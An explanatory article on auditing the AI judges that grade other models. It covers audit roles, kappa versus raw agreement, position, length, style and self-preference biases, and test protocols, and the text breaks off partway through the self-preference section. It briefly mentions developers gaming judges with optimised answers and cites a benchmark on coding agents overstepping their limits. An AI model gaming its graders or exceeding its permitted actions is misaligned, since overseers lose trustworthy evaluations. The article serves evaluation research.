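# Who should audit the AI judges that score other AI models

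## What an automated judge does and what it means to audit one

An automated judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or an autograder. The evaluated model is the one whose outputs the judge scores. Most judges are used in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The scores often appear on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The benchmark operator maintains the test, runs the judge and publishes the scores.

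Judges make mistakes, some of them systematic, so somebody has to check them. Who should check them depends on what a judge does and what the check is supposed to establish.

### One answer, from prompt to score

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, uses an automated judge. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message, and the model being evaluated writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of criteria for scoring that reply. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the criteria cover, for example, facts the reply must include and jargon it should avoid. A second model, GPT-4.1, then judges separately whether the reply meets each criterion.

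Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models from many developers, also runs HealthBench, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the score is calculated. Each criterion carries points, and some carry negative points for things a reply should not do. The score is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. For example, a rubric might have criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, plus one worth minus 5 for a dangerous suggestion. A reply that meets the first two and also makes the dangerous suggestion earns 11 points out of 20, or 55%. The headline score also deducts 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so at 3,000 characters this reply would score about 49%.

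Any dispute is likely to be over the verdicts, which depend on more than the choice of judge model. The judge configuration is everything that determines a judge's behaviour: the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the rule for combining verdicts. Two operators can grade the same tasks with different judges. Surge AI, which made the document-reading benchmark GDP.pdf, grades it with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis grades the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, also feeds the documents to the evaluated models differently, and warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

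### How models came to grade models

The older automatic methods, BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), count how many words an output shares with a reference text. This works badly when a question has many good answers, since two excellent travel posts about Hawaii may share few phrases. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by including only questions that a simple program can mark, so they miss much of what people value in a chatbot.

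*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a raw language model, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But on MT-Bench, the paper's own set of 80 open-ended two-part questions with GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA scored 2.61 out of 10 and Vicuna 6.39.

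People can still grade the open-ended answers in a small test, but large tests have too many. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to choose between two answers for easy pairs and 10.4 minutes for hard ones. The full test has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 9,750 pairs. At the faster rate, one person would need nearly 1,200 hours. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, estimates that its best judge took less than a thousandth of the time and money that nonexpert human graders did. The study had only three human graders per test and calls the estimate back-of-the-envelope, but the difference would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

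Low cost would not have been enough without some evidence that the verdicts were good. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, agreement on the first question of each pair fell to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% among people, where random verdicts would give 33%. The paper therefore supports only the claim that, on general questions, a strong model disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed among themselves. It has little bearing on medicine or law, where the right comparison is with specialists. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to check their judges against domain experts before using them.

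### Three formats

The MT-Bench paper also set out the three formats that benchmarks still use.

In single-answer grading, the judge receives one question and one answer and returns a number. With the MT-Bench prompt, the judge writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The judge reads each answer only once, which keeps the cost down. But two answers of slightly different quality may get the same number, and scores may rise or fall overall when the operator changes the judge model.

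In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Small differences are easier to catch this way, but the number of pairs grows quickly: 10 models make 45 pairs per question and 100 models make 4,950. Operators therefore sample the pairs and fit a statistical model to the results. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each evaluated model *i* a strength *s* and assumes that

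P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, and the operator converts these strengths into Elo points, the scale used in chess. Artificial Analysis uses a variant that also includes each judge's quality, estimated from past verdicts, so its published ratings already depend on an assumption about the judges.

A judge can also check an answer against a reference answer or a rubric that people or another program prepared beforehand. An example in the MT-Bench paper shows why this helps. A customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One model gave the total as $115 and another as $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, wrote out the right addition but gave its total as $295, and declared the second model right. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the problem, it gave the correct answer, $280. In 20 trials with mathematics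 questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately.

### Where the verdicts count

Three benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs in late 2026 give an idea of current practice.

| Benchmark | Task for the evaluated model | Format | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 difficult academic questions | Check against a reference answer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
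| GDP.pdf | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents | Check against a rubric | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Produce work files for 220 tasks from 44 occupations | Pairwise comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, one per comparison |

The rule for combining verdicts can magnify a judge's errors. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and its headline figure counts an attempt as a success only if the judge passes it on all of that task's criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of met criteria, with each error independent of the others, it would reject about 12% of answers that meet every criterion.

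HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf are both tests in the Intelligence Index, a single number that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. Five of the index's nine tests use an automated judge for at least part of the grading, and those five carry 60% of the weight. The other four use ordinary software checks.

Judges' verdicts also matter outside leaderboards. Developers commonly use a judge to sort a model's replies into refusals and compliance before stating in a safety report how often the model complied with harmful requests. The choice of judge can change this figure a lot. Dev and colleagues tested several judges on replies from HarmBench, a public test of this kind, that three people had already labelled. The best judge's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 10% of the scale. Scores from Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading, differed by 35%.

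Developers also use judges in training. The model under development produces several answers, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A bad verdict in training therefore changes the model, rather than only misstating what it can do, as on a leaderboard. Judging is also harder in training because the answers come from one model and resemble each other. When Feng and colleagues tested judges on such answers, the judges contradicted themselves roughly three times as often as on answers from a mixed group of models.

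### Four activities that people confuse

When a model gets the wrong score, the cause may be the judge, the rest of the test, or something the model's developer did. Each of these takes a different kind of check to find.

Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually verdicts from human experts, to see whether it is good enough for a task. Operators mostly do this before they start using a judge. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had selected for strong agreement with human judgement. Most models' scores on the index changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points.

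Auditing a judge involves more than validating it. The auditor starts from the judge configuration in actual use and asks whether the published scores support the conclusions people draw from them. This means repeating the validation, preferably with new labels, and confirming that the operator ran the configuration it described. The auditor also looks for systematic biases, such as position bias (preferring an answer because of where it appears) and self-preference (scoring its own or related models' answers above their merit), and works out whether the judge's errors could change a ranking. Even a careful validation can leave gaps. Artificial Analysis validated GPT-5.6 Luna on two tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a long-document test called AA-LCR, and now also uses it on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam that adds 272 questions with images. The validation result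 probably carries over to HLE-Diamond, but an auditor would want to confirm it.

Auditing the benchmark means examining the questions, the answer keys, the time limits and the choice of tasks. Version 1.1 of AA-LCR corrected the answer keys for 16 of the benchmark's 100 questions. Before that correction, even a judge that compared every answer with its key perfectly would have produced wrong scores on those questions.

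Auditing the company that built the evaluated model is a separate task. The auditor needs training records and interviews with staff to check whether the company trained the model on the test questions, whether the model it submitted is the one it sells, and whether it follows its own safety policy. A clean report on the judge doesn't answer any of these questions, though a press release can easily give the impression that it does.

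### Who the auditor is

Auditors in other fields distinguish three kinds of audit by the auditor's relationship to what is being audited, and these categories apply to AI judges too.

In a first-party audit, the body that makes or runs the judge also audits it. The August 2026 check by Artificial Analysis is an example, or at least the validation part of one, because the operator tested the judge, chose it and published the scores it produced.

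A second-party audit is an audit by somebody who relies on the judge. For example, a hospital that plans to buy a chatbot because of its HealthBench score could have its own doctors regrade a few hundred replies. The RAND study is close to a real case. RAND uses automated judges in its own evaluations of AI, and Dev and colleagues tested OpenAI and Anthropic models as judges, as a customer would. For the prompts that RAND wrote, however, the study is a first-party check. The label depends on which part of the judge configuration is being audited, so one organisation can be both a first and a second party.

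A third-party audit is an audit by an outsider with no stake in the result. Feng and colleagues, from universities in China and the United States, tested thirteen models as judges and found that even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The researchers had no model of their own in the comparison, although they did have an interest in promoting their new test suite.

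Outsiders usually cannot see as much as insiders, so choosing between them as auditors is not simple. The operator holds the private questions, the raw verdicts and the record of which configuration ran when. The developer of the judge model controls access to it and can withdraw it. But the operator and the developer both have something to gain or lose from the scores.

HealthBench shows how far the roles can overlap. OpenAI released the test, supplied the judge and checked the judge against doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the judge agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI then announced that two of its models had outperformed physicians' own responses, including GPT-4.1, which was also the judge. OpenAI did all of this evaluation itself, without offering an independent check.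 That doesn't prove the scores are wrong, and OpenAI published the conversations, rubrics and grading prompt so that others can repeat the exercise.

An operator that builds no models of its own has less at stake, but it still has to get its judges from companies it ranks. In the Intelligence Index, an OpenAI model is the only automated judge for tests that carry 45% of the weight. That may do little harm when the judge is matching a short answer to a key, but pairwise comparison leaves more room for taste. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 holds first place with 1,866 points, nine more than a model from Meta, and each score has a margin of error of about 26 points. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, is one of the three judges. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 comparisons in 100, so a very slight bias in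 one judge could decide which model comes first. To limit this risk, Artificial Analysis hides the models' names from the judges and uses judges from three companies. To find out whether these precautions work, an auditor needs the operator's record of each verdict and which judge gave it.

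## Testing a judge's agreement, consistency and bias

To test a judge, an auditor collects reference labels for a sample of answers and measures how often the judge agrees with them. The auditor then swaps the order of the answers, reruns the judge on identical inputs, and varies the answers' length and style. Finally, the auditor tests the judge on a second dataset. These steps aren't technically hard, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the sample and summarizing the results in a number that isn't misleading.

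In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) carried out much of this procedure on 21 judge models from nine providers. They used three public datasets: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had voted on; JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled by objective correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The judges produced about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs during March and April 2026. The researchers switched off or cut short the step-by-step reasoning of models that have it, so the figures may not hold for an operator who leaves it on.

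### Collecting the reference labels

The test sample should resemble the comparisons the judge makes in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were nearly equal in quality, and almost always when one was far better. If an auditor mostly samples pairs with a large gap in quality, the measured agreement will be higher than the judge's agreement at the top of a leaderboard, where the models are close.

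Labellers should work without seeing the judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed people a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the people called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some were probably correcting slips and others deferring to a fluent explanation, but the figures don't show how many did each. Auditors can still use the judge's explanations afterwards to find labelling mistakes, as long as they keep the original labels on record.

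At least two people should label part of the sample independently, because how often they agree with each other limits how often any judge can agree with them. MT-Bench voters agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. If each voter independently gives the majority's verdict with probability *q*, two voters agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 81% when *q* is about 89%. Even a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would then agree with a single voter only about 89% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% was close to the maximum. Some questions are harder than others, which would lower the maximum further.

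### When experts disagree

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If a labeller made a mistake or a criterion was unclear, the labellers can discuss the item, agree on a label and rewrite the criterion. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a simple case with 50 financial questions, where the labellers initially agreed on 49 and adjudication settled the other.

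Other items have more than one defensible verdict, and discussion won't change that. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where each labeller picks a single option, with response sets, where each labeller marks every option that fits. Suppose one labeller calls a sarcastic remark about a politician "toxic" and another calls it "not toxic", though both think either verdict is reasonable. Forced choice records a conflict, and the judge is counted as wrong against one of them whichever verdict it gives. Response sets record that both verdicts are acceptable, and the judge can answer in the same format.

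A judge can't fail an item on which every verdict is acceptable, so the auditor should report how many such items there are. Deleting disputed items is worse than keeping them, because it removes hard cases and raises the agreement figure. The auditor should also state whose judgement the labels represent. Licensed radiologists and ordinary users may disagree about a medical answer for good reasons, and pooling their votes would hide that disagreement.

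### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the label. If 90 of 100 answers are good and the judge passes all 100, its raw agreement is 90%, even though it caught none of the 10 bad answers.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. The other term, *p*ₑ, is the agreement expected if the judge and the labeller gave their verdicts at random, each keeping their own proportions of good and bad. In the example, the labeller calls 90% of answers good and the judge calls 100% good, so

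*p*ₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

Another judge catches 8 of the 10 bad answers but rejects 8 good ones. It also agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

AI judges in medicine do fairly well on kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten studies that reported it and found values from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The study with the lowest value had a raw agreement of 80%.

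Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, had this problem because some violations were very rare. For one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, kappa ranged from 0.85 to −0.02 across the study's categories, and the low values came with high raw agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court rulings, ratings on one scale matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and suits graded scores better than plain kappa.

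Some researchers therefore use other measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which both stay high when one label dominates and raw agreement is high. But like raw agreement, they can be high for a judge that is useless for finding bad answers. For the judge that passes all 100 answers, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89.

An auditor can avoid much of this by publishing the full table of verdicts against labels, so that anyone can calculate any of these measures. The table also shows how many bad answers the judge caught, which is often what the user wants to know. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. If bad answers are rare, the auditor should add more of them to the sample and disclose this, because the proportion of bad answers affects kappa.

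### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement badly overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and by their account a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench allows three verdicts, including a tie.

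The formula doesn't support that explanation. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

Ties account for much of the unexplained difference between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement without the comparisons that people had called a tie but included them when calculating kappa, so the two figures cover different sets of comparisons.

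*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) offers a check on how much this matters, because it kept ties in both raw agreement and kappa. It tested five judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer 214 times and the second 174 times, and declared 12 ties. The human labels favored the first answer 158 times and the second 145 times, with 97 ties. Those totals give chance agreement of 37.6%. Observed agreement was 66.0%, so kappa was 0.455. Norman and colleagues report almost the same kappa for this model, 0.447, but a raw agreement of 82.9%.

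The judge declared only 12 ties, so it must have got at least 85 of the 97 comparisons that people called ties wrong. Leaving out ties removes all of these errors. On the other 303 comparisons, Soumik's totals imply agreement between 83% and 87%, in line with the figure from Norman and colleagues. About 17 points of the 38-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore come from leaving out ties, and about 21 come from correcting for chance. This split is approximate because the studies used different samples and prompts, but it fits the original MT-Bench results, where counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people by 19 points.

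The formula works as expected on RewardBench, which has no ties. GPT-4.1 agreed with 90.6% of the labels there. With two possible verdicts and chance agreement of one half, kappa should be about 0.81, and Norman and colleagues report 0.809.

The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the size of the gap on MT-Bench is partly due to the counting method. An auditor should calculate both measures on the same comparisons and state how ties were handled. A judge that almost never declares a tie will pick a winner between equally good answers, and even a small bias can then decide which one wins.

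### Swapping the order and repeating the run

To test for position bias, the auditor gives the judge every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. In their tests, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Newer models were not always less biased, as GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.045. Results also did not carry over between models in the same family. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125.

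An auditor needs to measure both a judge's position bias and how often it changes its verdict. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of pairs. Its errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average, so its low bias score doesn't show that any single verdict is reliable.

The published figures for Qwen 3 8B, a flip rate of 0.189 and a bias of 0.192, seem inconsistent. If a judge never declares a tie, flips at that rate can move the first answer's share of wins by at most half as much, about 0.095. Ties may explain the difference, or the researchers may have scaled the bias measure differently. Anyone comparing a new judge with these results should publish the number of wins in each position and the number of ties.

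Repeating the run with nothing changed shows how stable the judge is. The auditor has to turn off caching, or the service may return a stored verdict and make the judge look perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two sets of verdicts. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, so the judges still changed some verdicts. Repeats within a few weeks can't detect longer-term drift, which needs separate checks.

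A judge can be very repeatable and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992, and also the worst position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and the second-worst position bias. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, but it is easy to explain, because a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

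Repeating the test unchanged also gives a baseline for the other tests. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when nothing is altered and 7% after an alteration, the alteration accounts for about two percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses this method on judges that decide whether an answer is safe under a written policy. The study rewords the policy without changing its meaning, counts the changed verdicts and subtracts the ordinary variation. By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording. The kappa between its two sets of verdicts was only moderate, because kappa doesn't subtract the ordinary variation.

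### Length and style

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer often contains more useful information. The two large studies seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict for all 21 judges. Soumik found a strong preference for longer answers in some of the same models.

Soumik took 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and had a model expand them to about 178 words without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the longer answer always wins. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so the true bias of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could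 easily be zero.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used real answers, which differ in accuracy and completeness as well as length. Padding may sway a judge when two answers are otherwise similar, but have no visible effect when one is clearly better. A correlation also can't show whether the longer answers deserved to win. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding, but they are artificial, and one model wrote all the filler. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt and measure.

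An auditor should use controlled pairs to find out whether a bias exists and real pairs to find out whether it changes the results. The auditor should also check that the judge values completeness. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases.

Style produced the largest effect in Soumik's study. Each judge compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These are averages over both orders, so position can't explain them.

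One objection is that Markdown may be easier to read. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. Two people is a small sample, and Soumik wrote the study. The preference also varied by topic in a way that makes some sense, since Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and had no overall preference in creative writing. Still, readability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. This matters a good deal for a leaderboard because models have different formatting habits.

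Soumik also concludes that position bias has become negligible, at 0.04 or less for every judge. That conclusion goes too far, because the test used two identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a test can miss position bias. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. But on 58 of 60 pairs of different answers that met the same number of requirements, it chose the answer in the same position in both orders.

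A position test therefore needs answers that differ. On real answers, Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would be about 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties. That is much more than 0.04 but still well below the model's style bias of 0.72, so Soumik's ranking of the two biases holds, at least for this judge.

### Nine ways of running a judge

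Soumik's main experiment compared nine ways to run a judge. The baseline was a plain prompt, and the others were swapping the order of the answers, taking a majority vote of one model's verdicts, combining judges from different families, scoring against a rubric, reasoning step by step, supplying a reference answer, and two combinations of these. The cheaper of the two combinations did best on MT-Bench. It asks the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step, runs the prompt with the answers in both orders, and declares a tie if the verdicts conflict.

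The table shows agreement with the labels on MT-Bench, including ties, and on LLMBar. Each pair in LLMBar has one clearly better answer and a worse one with superficial appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, cheaper combination | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, order swap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
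| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% |

With the cheaper combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015, or $0.40 and $6 for all 400 comparisons. It is safer to conclude that the cheap judge did about as well as the expensive ones than that it outperformed them, as Soumik claims, because the margin of error is about five points. The experiments date from April to June 2025, so the models and prices are now old.

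The LLMBar columns show that a method that suits one dataset can lower agreement on another. Swapping the order of the answers and declaring a tie whenever the judge's two verdicts conflict makes sense when people also declare many ties. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error, and the swap lowered agreement for all five judges. Step-by-step reasoning worked better there for Claude Sonnet 4, raising its agreement from 74% to 87%.

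Under the cheaper combination, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people improved by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone cut the preference to 0.49. An auditor who recommends a new prompt should therefore repeat the bias tests with it.

### Score scales and identical answers

Judges that give scores instead of comparing answers need a different test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor on a five-point rubric. They kept the descriptions the same and converted the scores back afterwards. A judge that follows the descriptions should give every answer the same final score on both scales.

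The researchers tested seven judges on five datasets and, as a baseline, had each judge repeat its scoring with nothing changed. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, Gemma 4 31B reproduced 97.7% of its own scores in the repeat but 80.8% after the scale was reversed, a loss of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 reproduced 86.2% and 81.9%, a loss of about four points. Without the baseline, the two judges would have looked about equally sensitive to the reversal. The loss was more than two points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset.

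Few operators would choose a scale on which 1 is the best score, and an unfamiliar scale might confuse a judge that works well with the usual one. The test shows that the numbers influence the verdicts, but not that the normal scores are wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both directions, which requires running the judge twice. This brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. Averaging any two runs removes some noise, so the reversal may not explain all of the improvement. On one dataset, BiGGen-Bench, the choice of direction changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges.

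Giving a judge two identical answers tests whether it reports differences that don't exist, since the correct verdict is always a tie. It is a poor test of position bias. Usami and colleagues pair this check with a second one, in which the judge has to pick the better of two different answers, because a judge that always declared a tie would pass the first.

Their results show why the pairing matters. Qwen2.5 32B never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 attempts, with either a neutral or a stricter prompt. But it picked the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and only 59% with the stricter one, mainly because it declared 67 ties in 204 comparisons instead of one. Zero errors in 102 attempts on identical answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

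Usami and colleagues also counted verdicts that their software couldn't read. One model, Devstral Small 2, broke the required output format by adding formatting to 211 of its 612 responses, and the researchers declined to certify it. An auditor who dropped such responses without reporting it would be testing the judge on a different sample from the one planned.

### A catalogue of biases

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve biases and provides CALM, an automated way to test for them. The table describes what may influence the judge for each bias.

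| Bias | What may influence the verdict |
|---|---|
| Position | The answer's place in the comparison |
| Verbosity | Extra length without better quality |
| Compassion-fade | The name of the model that wrote the answer |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | Irrelevant details |
| Fallacy oversight | A correct result that hides faulty reasoning |
| Authority | A citation, whatever its actual value as evidence |
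| Sentiment | The emotional tone |
| Diversity | A statement about the author's identity, such as sex or ethnicity |
| Chain of thought | Whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning |
| Self-enhancement | The judge's own authorship of the answer (self-preference) |
| Refinement awareness | The information that an answer is a revised version |

For most of these biases, CALM changes an answer or the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect which answer is better, then checks whether the verdict stays the same. The baseline is again a plain repeat. Claude 3.5, for example, kept its verdict in 91.5% of repeats, 86.5% of cases with an added citation, and only 61% of cases with an added claim about majority opinion. The six models Ye and colleagues tested are now out of date, so the list of biases is more useful today than the scores. An auditor can use it as a checklist and test the biases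 that could plausibly arise in the benchmark.

Developers can also game judges, so a judge that scores ordinary answers accurately may still misjudge answers optimised to win.

### A second dataset

A judge's performance on one dataset poorly predicts its performance on another. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found similar kappas for Llama 3.3 70B (0.465) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.489). On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.283 for Llama and 0.875 for Claude. Llama fell 15 places, from fifth to twentieth, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three datasets.

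The changes in rank exaggerate small differences in the MT-Bench scores. All 21 judges fall between 0.376 and 0.511 there, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. JudgeBench scores range from 0.271 to 0.875. The kappa values are more informative than the ranks, and they show a real difference between the tasks. MT-Bench labels record which answer people liked, while JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct, and a judge may be able to recognise only one of these.

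A judge can also become less stable on harder questions. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs. But Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, so an auditor can't assume that harder questions always make a judge less stable.

A judge's results can also vary widely within a single dataset. Usami and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.5 35B on 485 items and found that it picked the preferred answer 80% of the time with the strict prompt, enough to pass their test. On items about following precise instructions, it did so only 38% of the time. An auditor should break the results down by type of task, particularly if the benchmark relies heavily on one type.

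### A minimum protocol

Norman and colleagues condense their findings into five steps to complete before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Run every comparison in both orders and report position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off.
4. Use at least two datasets, one with labels based on preference and one with labels based on correctness.
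5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This protocol is a sensible minimum, but it has weaknesses. Kappa is a poor main result when one label dominates, so auditors should report the full table of verdicts with it. Position bias matters whether or not the judge is very repeatable. The 0.10 limit is only a rule of thumb, and it is far too loose for a leaderboard whose top models are a fraction of a percentage point apart. Temperature zero is a good setting for comparing models, but an audit of a working judge should use the operator's settings. The protocol also omits style bias, the largest bias in Soumik's tests, and does not measure how far the human labellers agree.

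The computing for these checks costs little. Running 400 comparisons from each of two datasets in both orders, three times each, takes 4,800 calls to the judge. At Soumik's prices, that would be about $2.40 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or $36 with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the expense is the labelling. If each comparison took the 7.3 minutes that Feng and colleagues measured for an easy pair, one person would need about 49 hours to label 400, and a second labeller would double the total hours.

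## Testing whether a judge favours its own model family

Swapping the order of two answers shows whether position affects a judge's verdict, but authorship needs its own test.

A judge can favour its own family for three reasons. It may recognise its own text, or score it highly because the style is familiar. The evaluated model's developer may have trained it on the judge's outputs, which taught it a style the judge scores highly. Or the two models may make the same mistakes, so the judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent bias caused by shared training data or shared mistakes.

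### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B each summarised 2,000 news articles and then compared pairs of summaries without seeing who had written them. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 100%, which means at least one model was overrating its own work. For example, if GPT-4 and Llama 2 each preferred their own summaries to the other's 60% of the time, they could not both be right.

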